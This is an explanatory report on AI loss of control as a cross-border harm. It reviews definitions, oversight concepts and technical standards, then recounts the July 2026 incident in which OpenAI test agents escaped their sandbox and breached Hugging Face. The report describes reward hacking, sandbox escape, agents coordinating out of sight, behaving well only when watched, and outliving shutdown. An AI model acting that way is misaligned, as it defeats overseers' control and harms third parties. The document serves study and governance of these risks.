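# Loss of human control over advanced AI as a cross-border harm, and how technical standards can address it

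## Control, oversight and technical standards: the basic terms

Loss of control over an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it; definitions differ on whether they can still regain control. The concern is mostly with general-purpose AI, which companies offer to customers in many countries at once, so a failure that begins in one country may cause harm in another. Technical standards are one of the proposed remedies. They are published, agreed specifications of terms, processes, performance or test methods. Other industries have long relied on them so that a buyer in one country can trust a product from another. How much they can help here depends on how an AI system comes to act in the world, and on which of the many things called "control" and "oversight" could stop it.

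### Models and agents

An AI *model* is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Developers train it rather than writing out its behaviour as rules. In pre-training, they expose a network of connected nodes to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections, called weights, when the network makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, second *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. A model is *general-purpose* if it can do many kinds of task, whereas a narrow model might only play chess or rank search results.

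Training determines how a model behaves, so an inspector can learn little about that behaviour from the program's source code. The usual alternative is an *evaluation*, a systematic assessment, before or after release, of a model or system's capabilities, vulnerabilities and possible effects.

To make a product, developers combine a model with other software into an AI *system*. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and links to other applications. Many systems also have filters that block harmful inputs or outputs.

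An *AI agent* is a system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, with limited human direction. A user gives it a goal in ordinary language. The model drafts a plan and writes an instruction for the first action. The software around the model, called scaffolding, carries out that action and feeds the result back to the model, which then writes the next instruction. This repeats until the model treats the goal as met or something interrupts the process.

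An agent acts on the world only through its tools and connections. A model with no tools can only produce text or images for somebody to read. With a mail account it can send messages, with a payment account it can make purchases, and with a rented server it can run programs. An agent's *affordances* are the resources through which it can affect the world, and its *permissions* are its authorisations to use them. An agent can have an affordance without permission, as when it can reach a computer over a network although nobody has authorised it to touch that computer. Affordances and permissions are also distinct from ability. A mediocre model with an administrator's password may be able to do more damage than a brilliant one with no network connection.

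*Containment* refers to technical barriers that limit what a system can reach. The typical example is a sandbox, an isolated environment where developers test a system with, for instance, no internet access and only a few files.

### Why several countries are involved

Different developers sometimes handle different stages of a model's development, and some rent computing power from a specialised provider. A firm can also build a customer-service chatbot on another company's system without training anything itself. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between closed-weight and open-weight models. Outsiders send requests to a closed-weight model through the developer's interface, so the developer can cut off a customer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run a copy that the developer cannot shut down.

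Suppose a company in the United States trains a model, and a firm in Ireland builds an agent on it and runs that agent on servers in Singapore. The agent begins sending commands that nobody intended, which disable the booking system of a hospital in Brazil. The developer, the operator and the people harmed are all in different countries, and the hospital never chose to use the agent. Avoiding AI doesn't give a country much protection either. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that over half the population used AI in some countries, while the share probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Countries where few people use AI can still have banks and hospitals on the same internet.

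*Cross-border harm*, which lawyers call transboundary harm, is damage that people suffer in one country from an activity carried out in another. The *source state* is the country where someone develops or runs the system, and the *affected state* is the country where the damage occurs. The hospital example arguably has three source states, which complicates any rule written for only one.

### Control and oversight

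Laws and guidelines ask for "human oversight" of AI more often than they explain it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed the literature on company management and on AI and found that writers often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably or without defining either. They started from an older definition in the study of corporations, which describes control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight, by contrast, means watching what others do without doing it oneself.

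They then sort measures by timing and level. *Control* covers technical and operational measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent a failure. *Oversight* covers measures taken after the event, as well as policy and governance work at any time. It mainly aims to detect failures, repair them, or give someone a reason to avoid the next one.

Control includes sandboxes, programmed limits on what a system may do, shutdown procedures, and rules that a person must approve an action before the system takes it (often called a "human in the loop"). Oversight includes accident reports, legal liability and reviews of activity logs.

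Manheim and Homewood class red-teaming as oversight, although one might expect anything that happens before a system's release to count as control. In a red-team exercise, specialists attack the system before release to find its weaknesses, but somebody still has to fix each flaw or block its effects. Similarly, an alarm that alerts staff to unusual behaviour prevents harm only if the staff have some means of stopping the system and enough time to use it. Manheim and Homewood therefore claim that preventive oversight always needs control behind it, which is the point in their paper that matters most for loss of control.

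Oversight without control can be adequate where mistakes are reversible. Banks miss some fraud as it happens, find it later and reverse the transaction. Such oversight works much less well where the harm is fast or permanent, and Manheim and Homewood conclude that passive oversight, in which nobody is watching continuously, is insufficient to prevent loss of control. Having a person watch continuously is not always enough either. A car's fuel injection runs too quickly for anyone to supervise it live. When a language model changes the code of a complex program, watching the changes achieves little because even the program's developers very often do not know what a change will affect, though engineers can test the changed code.

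One fair objection to this distinction is that the same measure can count as control or oversight depending on where the system's boundary is drawn. For example, a human inspector at the end of an automated production line is part of its control if the system includes both the line and the inspector, but provides oversight if the system is only the line. Manheim and Homewood concede that management decides where to draw this boundary, but they want the decision documented. They propose that for each measure a company record the risk it addresses, when it acts, what the humans do, the conditions under which it works, the ways it can fail, and how and when someone will review it. Stating only that there is a human in the loop would omit most of this information.

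Other writers also use the terms differently. Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. "Loss of control" uses the word in that sense, meaning that people lose this ability regardless of the measures they had in place to secure it. Researchers in the field known as "AI control" count red-teaming among their methods, contrary to Manheim and Homewood's scheme. The distinction still largely holds, as long as one asks whether any proposed safeguard could stop a failure before the harm is done. For some systems the answer may be no. Manheim and Homewood advise against assuming that control or oversight will make future autonomous systems safe, or will even be a workable way to reduce the risk for many of them.

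The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight but, in Manheim and Homewood's reading, does not define it clearly. This leaves standards bodies to decide what meaningful oversight is.

### Technical standards and the bodies that write them

In the narrow sense, a standard is a document that people establish by consensus and a recognised body approves, and that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. This is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, as quoted in *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a presentation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A circular to federal agencies from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2020) defines consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, after a fair consideration of objections. The circular also doesn't count codes of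 ethics or rules of personal conduct as standards. By these tests, an AI company's own safety policy is not a technical standard, and neither is a guideline that a government agency issues by itself.

A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. *Role of standards*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, separates requirements, which contain "shall" or "shall not", from guidelines. It also reports complaints that AI standards contain relatively few firm norms and that industry dominates the writing of them. *Conformity assessment* is checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard. The maker can do it and declare the result, or an outside body can test, inspect and certify.

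Five groups of bodies come up repeatedly:

- ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) do much of the international work through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. Each state can nominate one body as its ISO member, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) explains.
- CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, have had a joint AI committee since June 2021. A draft on quality management for the AI Act was out for public comment in October 2025, according to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026).
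- The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, publishes some standards jointly with ISO and IEC, among them the software life-cycle standard that *DIP-AI* (2025) builds on.
- NIST does measurement research, writes voluntary guidelines and contributes to the work of standards bodies. It is also trying out "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with public comment and then submits to those bodies.
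- TC260 is China's national technical committee on cybersecurity standards. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists a working group on AI security, and the meeting agenda from SESEC (2026) names a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, as the committee's chairman.

Standards are classified in different ways. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* groups tests with performance requirements and has separate categories for units of measurement and for compatibility between products. *State of play and future directions in industrial computer vision AI standards* (2025) separates tests from performance requirements, which is more useful here because measuring something is different from requiring a particular result. Four kinds of standards matter for loss of control.

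A *terminology* standard defines what words mean. ISO/IEC 22989, from 2022, defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs for a set of human-defined objectives. The 2024 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". The difference matters for a system that pursues an aim nobody gave it, which fits the second definition better than the first.

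A *process* standard sets out how an organisation should do its work. The best-known example is ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI, which some regard, along with its companion documents, as SC 42's flagship products. The standard applies to the organisation, so a company could presumably run an orderly management system and still release an agent that it cannot reliably stop.

A *test method* standard lets two laboratories test the same thing in the same way and compare their results. It does not have to define an acceptable result. One example is the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI, which includes two parts on red-teaming, according to NIST.

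That is the purpose of a *performance* standard, which OMB defines as one that states the required results without stating the methods for achieving them. An example would be a rule that an operator must be able to halt an agent within a fixed number of seconds, with the engineering left open. Clear examples are hard to find in AI, but F.781.2, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, comes close. It sets test protocols and evidence thresholds for AI-driven medical software, though ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) classifies it under conformity and audit.

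Performance standards are probably the kind most needed to address loss of control, but they depend on the other kinds, because nobody can enforce a required result without agreed terms for it and an agreed way to measure it. NIST's ranking of priorities gives some indication of how far off performance standards may be. NIST places terminology and test methods among the topics that are urgent and ready for standardisation, while conformity assessment needs more scientific work first. Interpretability (how far humans can understand a model's inner workings) and the design of human–AI interaction for decision-making are in the last group, which still needs "significant foundational work". These two topics are close to what Manheim and Homewood say a human supervisor must have, which is an understanding of the system and a workable way to intervene.

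## What counts as loss of control

Published definitions of "loss of control" differ, and people use the term both for a coding agent that ignores an instruction and for human extinction. A company that must report every loss of control needs to know which events count, and so does a committee writing a standard to prevent them.

### Four definitions

The *International AI Safety Report*, for which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, defines loss of control narrowly. The 2026 edition (Bengio et al.) counts only cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead required "no clear path to regaining control", which left open whether a case would count if recovery were possible but extremely costly. The 2026 wording includes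 such cases.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, refers to risks that arise when people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources of these risks, including deception, self-replication and misalignment (a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend).

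The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has a longer definition. It lists seven behaviours, any one of which counts as loss of control, and only the last mentions harm. The system must do at least one of the following: act against its instructions or programming, break rules that its designers or operators set, alter safety constraints without authorisation, go beyond its intended scope, pursue unintended goals, subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms, or otherwise behave so unpredictably that it harms humanity.

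*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

Only the international report by Bengio and colleagues makes the difficulty of recovery part of the definition. If an operator loses control of an agent at noon and easily switches it off at one o'clock, that is a loss of control under the Senate bill and arguably under the EU Code, but not under the international report. Usage in other industries doesn't settle the matter. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a review for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that in aviation the term can refer to an aircraft's deviation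 from its intended flight path. A pilot may correct such a deviation in seconds. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the international report's definition because that definition singles out catastrophes. The paper also distinguishes cases where recovery is extremely costly, for which governments need a response plan, from cases where it is impossible and only work done beforehand can help.

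The definitions also differ on how capable the system must be. The Senate bill covers any AI model, program or tool, so, read literally, it would include a spam filter that breaks its operator's rules. The bill's threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training only determines which developers must submit their systems to government testing. The other three definitions cover only general-purpose AI, and Somani and colleagues also require it to be autonomous. Some writers reserve the term for machines more intelligent than humans. Bengio and colleagues do not, but they think a system would need to evade oversight, carry out long plans and block countermeasures. In February 2026, before the breach that July, they judged that existing systems could not do this well enough.

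RAND's definition refers to oversight and the others mostly to control, but this difference matters little because oversight that "constrains" a system is already control in Manheim and Homewood's sense. The choice of word matters more when a definition refers only to an AI operating beyond human oversight. An agent that works overnight with nobody watching is beyond oversight in the ordinary sense, but its owner may still be able to stop it easily in the morning.

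The EU definition is also odd in referring to a model rather than a system. Read literally, it could cover every open-weight release, because the developer cannot shut down the copies even if each one does exactly what its user asks. The drafters presumably did not intend this.

### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues considered the existing definitions of loss of control too vague to act on, so they tried to work out what writers mean by the term. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, looking for scenarios that explained in some detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four definitions, including those in the EU Code, the Senate bill and the 2025 international report. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in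 engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The others involve a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

They then plotted the 12 scenarios on two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting it means keeping the AI system from doing more damage and halting whatever it has already set off, but does not include repairing the damage already done.

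Both axes run from 0 to 100 and use money as a stand-in. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the damage in dollars, divided by the logarithm of 550 trillion, so that damage of $1 scores 0 and damage of $550 trillion scores 100. Stix and colleagues use the graph to distinguish three degrees:

- *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but that people can contain easily, with damage below about $1.4 billion (a score of 62). In their view this is not loss of control at all.
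- *Bounded loss of control* covers events that cause great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. In one of them, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and people eventually take the affected systems offline and recover slowly.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and affects humanity as a whole. The four extinction scenarios belong here.

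The $1.4 billion threshold comes from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. They could have chosen a lower one, because the same assessment used $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. The threshold also reflects the size of the American economy, which makes it a poor fit for cross-border harm. A $1 billion loss would count only as a Deviation even if it fell entirely on a country with an annual output of $5 billion.

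The graph supports the three degrees less firmly than it may seem to. Stix and colleagues could not estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes, which puts every scenario on the diagonal. The graph therefore cannot show a disaster that is enormous but brief, or a system that does little damage but that nobody can remove. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, roughly twenty times the threshold, so the data would fit a boundary anywhere between the two. People who write scenarios about AI also tend to write about catastrophes, so the lack of small events is weak evidence that the term excludes them.

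Stix and colleagues concede much of this. They describe the boundaries as inexact, admit that extinction is unusually easy to put a price on, and invite others to find a better measure than money. The degrees still let people say how bad a loss of control they mean, but they are less useful during an incident, when nobody yet knows what the damage will be.

### How a control loop fails

One can also define loss of control by its mechanism, regardless of the damage. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method that engineers in safety-critical industries have used for decades. STAMP is a model of accidents, and STPA is its technique for finding hazards. In both, safety means keeping a system within set bounds, called safety constraints, and control is lost when the system leaves them.

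The model is a loop with four main parts. A *controller* decides what should happen, based partly on its beliefs about how the system works (its "process model"). It issues a *control action*, such as a changed instruction or a shutdown command. The *controlled process*, which here includes the AI, responds or fails to respond. *Feedback* about the result goes back to the controller, which chooses its next action. A control action can be unsafe if it is missing when needed, does harm, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or not long enough. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to cause particular trouble with AI, which can act much faster than the people supervising it.

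Their worked example is a hypothetical agent that reads chat messages for an intelligence agency and flags possible bomb threats. The agency's staff are the controller. They can change the agent's instructions, update its software or shut it down. For feedback, they check a sample of conversations, with the agent's decisions and reasons, and follow the news. The danger is that a real threat goes unflagged, and this can happen at any point in the loop:

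- The staff choose the wrong terms for the agent to look for, or miscalculate its error rate. They may also depend on the agent so heavily that they leave its mistakes uncorrected. If people planning attacks adopt new coded language, the staff may go on believing that the agent works as well as before.
- The staff make the right decision, but testing and approval delay the update, and the agent misses threats in the meantime.
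- The agent receives the instruction and does something else. For example, its training may have taught it to value privacy, so that it avoids flags that would identify people. It may also have found better warning signs than the terms on the staff's list. If the staff then force it back to the list, their correction makes an attack more likely.
- The agent behaves well only in the conversations that it expects the staff to check, so the feedback looks reassuring and nobody intervenes.

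Only some of these failures require an AI with aims of its own. A slow approval process or an incompetent spot check is enough for control to fail. Including such failures is the main advantage of this account over definitions that begin with a rogue machine. A standards committee could also write a requirement for each part of the loop, such as a maximum delay between the decision to stop an agent and its stopping.

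Barrett and colleagues examined only a single simple loop with a human controller and an AI already in operation. They left out self-modifying systems and interactions among several agents, and they call it an open question whether the method would work for AI far more capable than people. The definition also does not measure severity. It counts both one missed threat and a global catastrophe as departures from a safety constraint, so a regulator who adopted it would still need a way to decide which departures matter.

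### Losing control without a single failure

In the chat-monitoring example, the staff might know they should switch the agent off but decide not to. Barrett and colleagues list several reasons people become unwilling to act. A company may rely on the system for revenue, a public service may be unable to run without it, and powerful investors may resist any limit on it. Managers who have staked their reputations on a project may not want to see its problems. Organisations also relax their safety rules after a period without accidents, although they may just have been lucky.

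Kulveit and colleagues named the large-scale version of this *gradual disempowerment* in 2025. People hand over decisions to AI bit by bit until they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. This can happen without any system failing or disobeying anyone, and each step may be reasonable. For example, a firm automates its purchasing because its competitors have done so, and a ministry lets an AI system draft its budget because the drafts are good. After some years, neither has staff who could do the work themselves. As the economy, the culture and the state come to depend less on human participation, they are under less pressure to serve human preferences.

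Writers disagree on whether disempowerment counts as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues call it "passive" loss of control and mostly deal with it elsewhere, under risks to human autonomy. Gruetzemacher includes it as a form of "accidental" loss, as opposed to "adversarial" loss, where an AI system deliberately works against human control. Stix and colleagues leave it out because its outcome is too uncertain to put a price on. That seems a fair reason to leave it off their graph but a weak one for excluding it from the definition of loss of control.

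Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, offer a definition that easily covers gradual disempowerment. They argue that most of the literature never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, excluding those that would come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. This requires four things: the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to cope with whatever arises in the environment; and subordinate parts whose goals fit the overall one.

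On this view, asking whether control has been lost only makes sense if we specify whose control and over what. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with the *Titanic*. The ship could have survived the flooding of four watertight compartments, so the crew could have lost control of those four and still reached New York. When a fifth flooded, they lost the ship. With enough lifeboats and a timely evacuation, the passengers would probably still have reached New York, late and cold but with their most important goals intact.

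People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can handle. These courts lose some of their ability to reach sound verdicts, although no AI has taken over that task.

This makes the definition helpful for thinking about cross-border harm. The Brazilian hospital in the earlier example lost control of its bookings, even if the agent's operator could have switched the agent off at any time. But the definition is so broad that it includes a broken thermostat, as Chin and colleagues accept, and they say that such losses of control have existed for a long time. A law that required companies to report every one of them would be unworkable.

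### Four hard cases

The differences between the definitions show up most clearly in awkward cases. The table applies the wording of each definition as literally as possible.

| Case | Bengio and colleagues | European Commission | U.S. Senate | Somani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a company's database by mistake | No | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, unless a catastrophe was possible |
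| A stolen model obeys the thief | No | Unclear | Yes, if it breaks its designers' rules | Depends on whose oversight counts |
| An agent leaves its test environment and people stop it within days | Only if stopping it was extremely costly | Yes | Yes | Only if a catastrophe was possible |
| Nobody dares to switch a system off | Arguably | Unclear | No, if it follows its rules | Arguably |

Stix and colleagues describe a real case in which a coding agent wiped a company's live database although it had been told to change nothing. People could not "reliably direct" the agent, so the EU Code's definition of loss of control seems to apply. Stix and colleagues argue that the drafters can't have meant to include this case, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and systemic risks must have a significant impact on the EU market. That reading is reasonable, but it depends on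 a part of the Code outside the definition.

Controlling the agent is also different from recovering the data. The company could stop its agent at once and still never get the database back. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a definition in which the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes, which on one reading includes a company without a backup. Such damage can also spread beyond one company. According to Chin and colleagues, an AI agent deleted and rebuilt a cloud-computing environment at Amazon Web Services in December 2025, which led to an outage of more than 13 hours.

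Whether the stolen model counts as loss of control depends mainly on whether "anyone" includes criminals. The developer cannot direct, correct or stop the stolen copy, but the thief can, so someone still controls it. It seems best to call this theft followed by misuse. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a US bill, similarly lists the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model as separate safety incidents. The classification would change if the thief also lost control of the copy.

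An agent that leaves its test environment, as in the breach of July 2026, is the hardest case for any definition that depends on the outcome. If its developer stops it after three days at modest expense, no loss of control occurred in the international report's sense, but nobody could have known that on the first day. Emergency responders need a definition they can apply while the agent is still running, and Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The broader EU wording works better here because staff can check immediately whether their commands have any effect.

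In the last case, an AI system balances a country's electricity grid and its off switch works, but its operators believe that turning it off would cause weeks of blackouts. The system follows every rule, so nothing in the Senate bill applies. Whether people still have the "ability" to shut it down, as the EU definition puts it, depends on whether an option that nobody would take counts as an ability. Regaining control would be extremely costly, which fits the wording of the international report, although Bengio and colleagues concentrate on systems that actively undermine control. Gruetzemacher includes cases in which people cannot collectively decide to switch AI systems off. This seems right, because a switch that nobody will use protects the people who depend on the grid little more than a broken one would.

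### The line with misuse and malfunction

In misuse, a person deliberately causes harm with an AI system that does what they want, so the system is still under human control. Bengio and colleagues therefore classify loss of control under malfunctions, separately from malicious use.

A malfunction becomes a loss of control when correction stops working, and most malfunctions don't reach that point. Chin and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave discounts against company policy. An airline can end such a problem by correcting the chatbot or taking it offline. A loss of control doesn't require an AI with hostile goals. Stix and colleagues think that either misalignment or a "pure malfunction" could set one off, and that pure malfunctions might still occur occasionally if researchers solved misalignment.

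Misuse and loss of control overlap when someone instructs an AI system to undermine human control. Bengio and colleagues note that a person might do this out of malice or a belief that people should have less control over AI. This is misuse while the system does what the person wants. If it continues after that person tries to stop it, it is also a loss of control. The damage in another country might look the same in both phases, but the remedies differ. Stricter checks on who may use the model could have kept it from this person, but they would not stop a system that is already running and no longer responds to anyone's commands.

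## The 2026 incidents: AI agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to attack a real company, so this was not misuse. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident", and published a technical report in August. Hugging Face and a group of outside researchers also published accounts. The three accounts disagree on some points, including what the agents were seeking.

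### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must attack a target program through a specified weakness. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The models also ran without the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with its safeguards on. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used the prototype, which carried out most of the intrusion.

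OpenAI relied on containment instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but it could install software packages from a server inside OpenAI's research network. That server could fetch files from the internet, and many agents shared it.

Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks remain unsolved by any model. An agent with such a task and a large reasoning budget rarely gave up, and the longer it worked, the more likely it was to start probing its surroundings for another way to pass. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns a reward without doing the task as its designers intended.

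OpenAI's training had encouraged this kind of probing. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its tools could not set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI later found that such probing had become more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the prototype.

### Two months of warnings

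OpenAI's report describes several earlier events that, with hindsight, look like rehearsals:

- On 8 May, an agent in training could not open some files that its task depended on. It tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed.
- On 12 and 13 May, agents began leaving notes for one another on that server. Another agent, which did have internet access, used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a missing file.
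- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server. An internal team noticed some of this at around the same time.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the server made it unavailable. Staff investigated the next day, found that agents had obtained administrator access, and took the server offline.

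OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the public internet just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

The May activity may have gone further than the report suggests. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, says that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. Other researchers who reviewed the evidence thought this looked like a search for weaknesses, though neither they nor OpenAI found any link to the July breach. OpenAI said its report had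 already disclosed the 13 May event.

Wiedermann-Moeller thinks OpenAI could have prevented the July breach if it had caught this behaviour in May. That is plausible but hard to prove. The decision on 27 June to let the run continue is stronger evidence of a missed chance, because by then staff had seen what the agents were doing.

### The breach

On the evening of 8 July, one agent with an impossible task set up a new message board on the rebuilt server. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700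 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents first needed a base outside OpenAI. On 9 July they took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet, and they later launched much of the attack from there. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

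The breach of Hugging Face's own systems began on 11 July. Agents uploaded specially prepared datasets that made the company's data-processing servers first reveal secrets and then run the agents' commands. OpenAI reports that the agents went from one of these servers to administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the servers, collected credentials for internal services and downloaded four private code repositories.

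Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives the most detailed timeline. Its summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), counts about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. This total includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, some of which took place outside its systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) breaks the total down by day. The 3,779 actions on 9 July went into escaping and setting up a channel for sending commands, and another 7,677 actions took place on 11 July.

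Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI says much the same. According to METR, however, the agents had worked out how to produce a passing answer for any of their tasks within hours of setting up the message board. They did not use this method because they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the answer and disqualify them. METR therefore concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without leaving OpenAI's network.

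METR's version seems better supported because it is based on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that include their written reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the agents' actions. But METR's researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says the report discloses any other removals that were important to the conclusions.

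### The week before OpenAI recognised its own models

Hugging Face was the first to notice the compromise. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that an AI-assisted monitoring system flagged it. The company removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines.

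On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alarm about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems led it to connect its agents to the breach. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs within six hours of the alarm. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the breach, and that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server.

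OpenAI thus recognised that its own models were responsible a week after the intrusion had ended and four days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI's first public statement said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the alert on 19 July, but it could suggest that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face, which it had not. If the agents had not touched OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the company might have taken much longer to link them to the attack.

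The agents were easier to stop than to notice. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's family of models, but on 29 July they found one more version still running.

### What the agents damaged, and where

The agents did little damage compared with the access they gained. Hugging Face says the only customer content they reached was five datasets, which appear to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a related test. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. The agents also read records of search queries and, according to OpenAI's report, copied some private data, at least some of it encrypted, into public repositories. They changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed an edit, but the edit never became part of the company's software.

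Neither OpenAI's report nor Hugging Face's first disclosure gives the cost of the response, but that cost would have to be enormous to count as more than a Deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale. The access itself is more worrying, because an intruder who wanted to do harm could have tried to alter software or models that people in many countries download from Hugging Face.

The breach also affected other companies' customers. OpenAI counted four such accounts, each on a different other service. The agents used one account to relay and store material and another to store data. They only read from the remaining two.

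Little is known about which countries the incidents affected. OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the United States, though Hugging Face also has a large office in Paris. OpenAI's report mentions Hugging Face servers in four "public cloud regions", areas where a cloud company groups its data centres, but does not identify the regions or their countries. It also does not name the service where the agents stored much of their material or give the nationality of any user whose credentials they took. The clearest sign of an effect outside the United States comes from a separate incident. Claims Journal reports that outside researchers linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki, but it does not say where the wiki's servers were or what damage it suffered.

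The accounts also differ on which authorities Hugging Face told. Hugging Face says only that it reported the breach to "law enforcement agencies". *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says these were local police, while The Decoder says Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, and both may be right. None of these accounts mentions a police force or agency outside the United States, and OpenAI's report does not mention contacting any police force or government agency.

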